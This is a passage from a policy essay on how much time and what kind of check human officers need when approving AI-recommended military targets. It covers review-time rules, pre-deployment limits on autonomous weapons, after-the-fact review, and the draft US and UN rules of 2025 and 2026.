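The floor also measures elapsed time rather than attention. If 100 recommendations appear together, the five seconds pass for all of them at once, so an officer could approve the whole list after spending an average of a twentieth of a second on each. Even an officer who took them one at a time could approve 720 an hour, nine times the rate reported for Maven. A limit on approvals per person would work better when recommendations queue up. At 12 an hour, for example, an officer would have five minutes for each target.

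### Inherent and induced scarcity

Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, begin by distinguishing two kinds of time scarcity. Scarcity is inherent when the threat itself limits the time available, as in a nuclear attack, where missiles typically arrive in less than 30 minutes. It is induced when commanders press people to keep up with a machine, as officers reported from Gaza.

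Campaigners and lawyers developed the idea of meaningful human control for autonomous weapons. It requires a person to have both the formal authority and a real ability to prevent mistakes. Amoroso and colleagues extend it to decision-support systems. They say officers must be able to assess whether the machine has perceived the situation correctly, judge its advice carefully, foresee the likely effects of acting on it, and reject it if necessary.

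For nuclear warning, they question a common argument that AI would give leaders more time by detecting launches sooner. Leaders would also have to make sure that the alarm was real, so

time gained = time saved in detection − extra time spent checking

If software saved four minutes but its warnings took six minutes longer to check, leaders would have two minutes less to decide. A high accuracy score would not remove the need to check, because it doesn't show whether a given alarm is one of the rare false ones. Trying to understand an opaque system's reasons could take even longer.

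The argument is sound as a warning, but Amoroso and colleagues don't measure either quantity. Leaders would check a warning from human analysts too, so only the extra checking an AI warning requires counts against the AI. Some of that checking could also happen in parallel, with one team comparing satellite and radar data while another briefed the president.

The main evidence for induced scarcity is disputed testimony about Israeli targeting. One officer said superiors judged staff by how many targets they generated. Amoroso and colleagues conclude that the practice broke the duty to take precautions in attack, but this depends on the officers' account being right.

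Amoroso and colleagues propose three remedies. Designers should build systems that slow people down at high-stakes decisions and warn them when they are likely to rely on the machine too much. Commanders should define who is responsible for what, because officers can blame the software if they follow its bad advice but may take all the blame if they override it and turn out to be wrong. Training should teach officers to doubt a system as well as operate it.

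The first remedy works much better for a list of buildings than for an approaching missile. None of the three directly limits how many targets a commander can demand, although Amoroso and colleagues also want states to restrain the race for speed. Their standard is harder to enforce than a set number of seconds, because an inspector can't measure an officer's ability with a clock. A military could test that ability by planting known errors in exercises and counting how many the officers caught.

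### Judging before the system is switched on

When the deadline is physical, people can make more of the decisions in advance. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), would have states limit a weapon's autonomous operation by target type, duration, area and number of engagements. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged the group to keep a later provision that only a human can change the system's targets and mission.

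Such limits reduce the number of chances to make a mistake. Suppose that civilian vehicles are spread evenly over an area:

expected wrong attacks = vehicles per km² per hour × area × hours × chance of misidentifying each

If two vehicles per square kilometre appear each hour and the weapon misidentifies one in 200, a six-hour patrol over 50 square kilometres would produce three mistaken attacks on average. A one-hour patrol over five square kilometres would produce 0.05. The error rate is the same in both cases, and nobody has to read anything during the patrol. The drawback is that the weapon will miss any enemy outside its area or hours.

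The type of target matters because some targets change status faster than others. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) recommends restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. It contrasts these with a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use. An approval to attack the bus given in the morning may be wrong by the afternoon, while a tank remains a military object. The restriction would not stop a weapon from attacking a friendly tank.

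Testing can reveal faults that affect many cases, provided there are enough trials. The chance of seeing an error at least once is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

where e is the error rate and n the number of independent trials. An error that occurs once in 100 cases has a 95 percent chance of appearing in about 300 trials. One as rare as Patriot's hits on friendly aircraft in 2003, about 1 in 20,500 flights, would need about 61,000. Testers can find such faults sooner by choosing difficult cases deliberately, for instance friendly jets descending towards a battery.

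Crews can then study the results. An average person could read about 14,000 words in an hour of training, compared with 20 in the five seconds before an engagement. A Patriot crew that had read about those descending jets would have needed only a glance at the track to remember the danger. But crews cannot learn from this training which aircraft is in front of them in a given engagement.

### Judging afterwards

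People who review a strike afterward can use evidence that nobody had at the time. Gizmodo reports that the HALO Act, a bill introduced by Senator Adam Schiff, would require detailed records of how the military selected targets so that others could review the decisions later. The bill would also give a human commander the final say over actions by autonomous weapons.

The sooner the results of a later review reach the people still approving strikes, the more mistakes it can prevent. If a unit attacks 100 targets a day and 10 percent are wrong, a ten-day review ends after 100 mistaken strikes, and a one-day review ends after ten. Neither review can help the people those strikes have already killed. In cyber defence, staff can often reverse an action, so a late review can repair some of the damage as well as prevent further mistakes.

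Each moment of judgment suits different errors:

| Error | Before use | During review | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile criteria too broad, as with the Tornado | Testing can find it | A second source can expose it | Investigators can find it and correct the criteria |
| A militant's phone now belongs to his brother | General testing shows only how often this happens | A recent call can expose it | Possible if someone identifies the victim |
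| A school still listed as a military building | Analysts can compare old records with new images | A recent image can expose it | Easy to find, but too late |
| A civilian enters the target area | Limits on time and place make it less likely | A live picture can show it | Investigators can count the harm |

Later review can also miss errors. A strike may destroy the evidence of who was there, and a log that contains only the machine's sources will repeat the machine's mistakes. Even a correct finding doesn't help crews if it never reaches them, as happened with the Army's test results on Patriot.

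### Tested reliability or a readable reason

For a system as fast as Trophy, a measured error rate is more useful than an explanation. A commander who knows how often the system fails can decide beforehand whether to switch it on near infantry. The argument also applies to slower systems. In several of the experiments, written explanations made people trust wrong advice more, whereas a more accurate system would have given them wrong advice less often.

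The strongest reply is that a system that is reliable in one place may not be reliable in another. ARI reports that Maven's image recognition was trained mainly on data from the Middle East and Afghanistan, and was of little use for monitoring refugees in Ukraine until developers added images from there. An enemy can also create conditions that the testers never tried. Researchers have made an image-recognition system read a stop sign as a speed limit sign by putting tape on the stop sign. An operator would not learn of either problem from an error rate measured in last year's trials.

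A longer explanation of the model's reasoning might also fail to warn the operator, but a short note about the model's tests could. "Never tested in snow" takes about a second to read, and an officer can tell whether it applies by looking at the weather. ARI's second proposal would help produce such notes. Before winning a Pentagon contract, a supplier would have to demonstrate qualities including robustness and explainability, and document the training data, known failures and suitable uses.

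A commander should therefore decide whether to use a system, and how widely, based on its reliability. Within those limits, the operator needs to know how the present case differs from the test cases, and needs a separate source of information about anything that could have changed since the tests.

### The faster adversary

Viteznik acknowledges that if China or Russia fielded weapons that fire at machine speed, a five-second wait could put US forces at a disadvantage. The objection is strongest in a duel. If two ships each need 20 seconds from detection to launch, adding five seconds to one ship's time makes it take 25 percent longer, and the other may destroy it first. An enemy who knew the rule could also plan attacks around the wait.

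She replies that US forces already live with delays from slow data links, and that systems such as Aegis and Patriot leave supervisors a few seconds to intervene. These examples show that forces can tolerate some delay, but the new pause might add to the existing ones. A better reply is that most of the targets in Gaza and Iran were not racing to fire first. If finding and striking a building takes an hour, five more seconds lengthen the process by 0.14 percent. The proposal includes a waiver and exemptions for cases where the target could fire first.

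Jamming is a harder problem because a drone that has lost its radio link cannot receive approval, however long it waits. ARI considers this the strongest military case for autonomy, but also the most dangerous, since nobody can call the drone back. Commanders could approve particular targets before launch and have the drone return if it can't find them. That would preserve human judgment about the target, but the drone would miss some opportunities and would still be relying on information from before take-off.

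Speed also has less military value when the target is wrong. Firing at a friendly aircraft five seconds sooner gains nothing, and an enemy can use decoys to make a predictable system waste its missiles. This argument justifies a delay only if people use the time to catch such mistakes, and five seconds will seldom be enough.

### What the rules require

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, which President Trump ordered the Pentagon in June 2026 to update, sets no minimum review time and does not expressly require that operators have enough time for review. It requires autonomous weapons to complete engagements within a period and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If they cannot, they must stop or ask for further human input. This requirement limits how long the weapon operates but does not limit how quickly a person may approve its targets.

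The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and dozens of other countries have endorsed, is not legally binding. Endorsing states agree to test military AI, to be able to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways, and to train personnel to understand a system's limits and avoid automation bias. The declaration does not explicitly require that operators have enough time for review, and it sets no minimum.

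Several bills in Congress would go further. Just Security reports that five senators introduced military AI bills in May and June 2026, and Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed a Senate draft of the annual defence bill that, unlike the House draft, would strengthen human oversight of autonomous weapons. The House bill that would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source also calls for "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for intentionally lethal uses, according to Axios. The "or" means that oversight alone would be enough, and that could mean watching a system that acts by itself. Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026) argues that human judgment can't be reduced to who clicks last. The second-source requirement is the most promising part of the bill because it specifies what the reviewer must do and would make the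 review last as long as that check takes.

At the UN, the December 2025 draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and for measures against automation bias. It did not require sufficient time for review or specify a number of seconds for it. It required timeliness only for deactivating a weapon. According to the ICRC, the July 2026 draft also required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

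The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. At a preparatory meeting the following week, the group's chair said the agreed elements included human judgment and control, measures to reduce risk, and accountability, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He did not mention a minimum review time in his summary. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced last-minute changes and had important paragraphs deleted. Russia maintained that each state should choose its own forms of control. Shortly before the adoption, Turkey had said for the record that the text should not be read as requiring constant direct human control at every phase, a United Nations transcript shows.

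The report's definition covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Software that only recommends targets to an officer seems to fall outside it, however briefly the officer reviews them. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari warns that the boundary is unclear. Because the definition depends on what a combination of weapons and other technology can do, it might also include sensors and analytical software that feed an autonomous weapon.

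On 21 November 2026, the convention's members agreed to spend two more years developing a possible accord, without committing to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Seven countries had proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook, but the convention decides by consensus, so any country can block an agreement.
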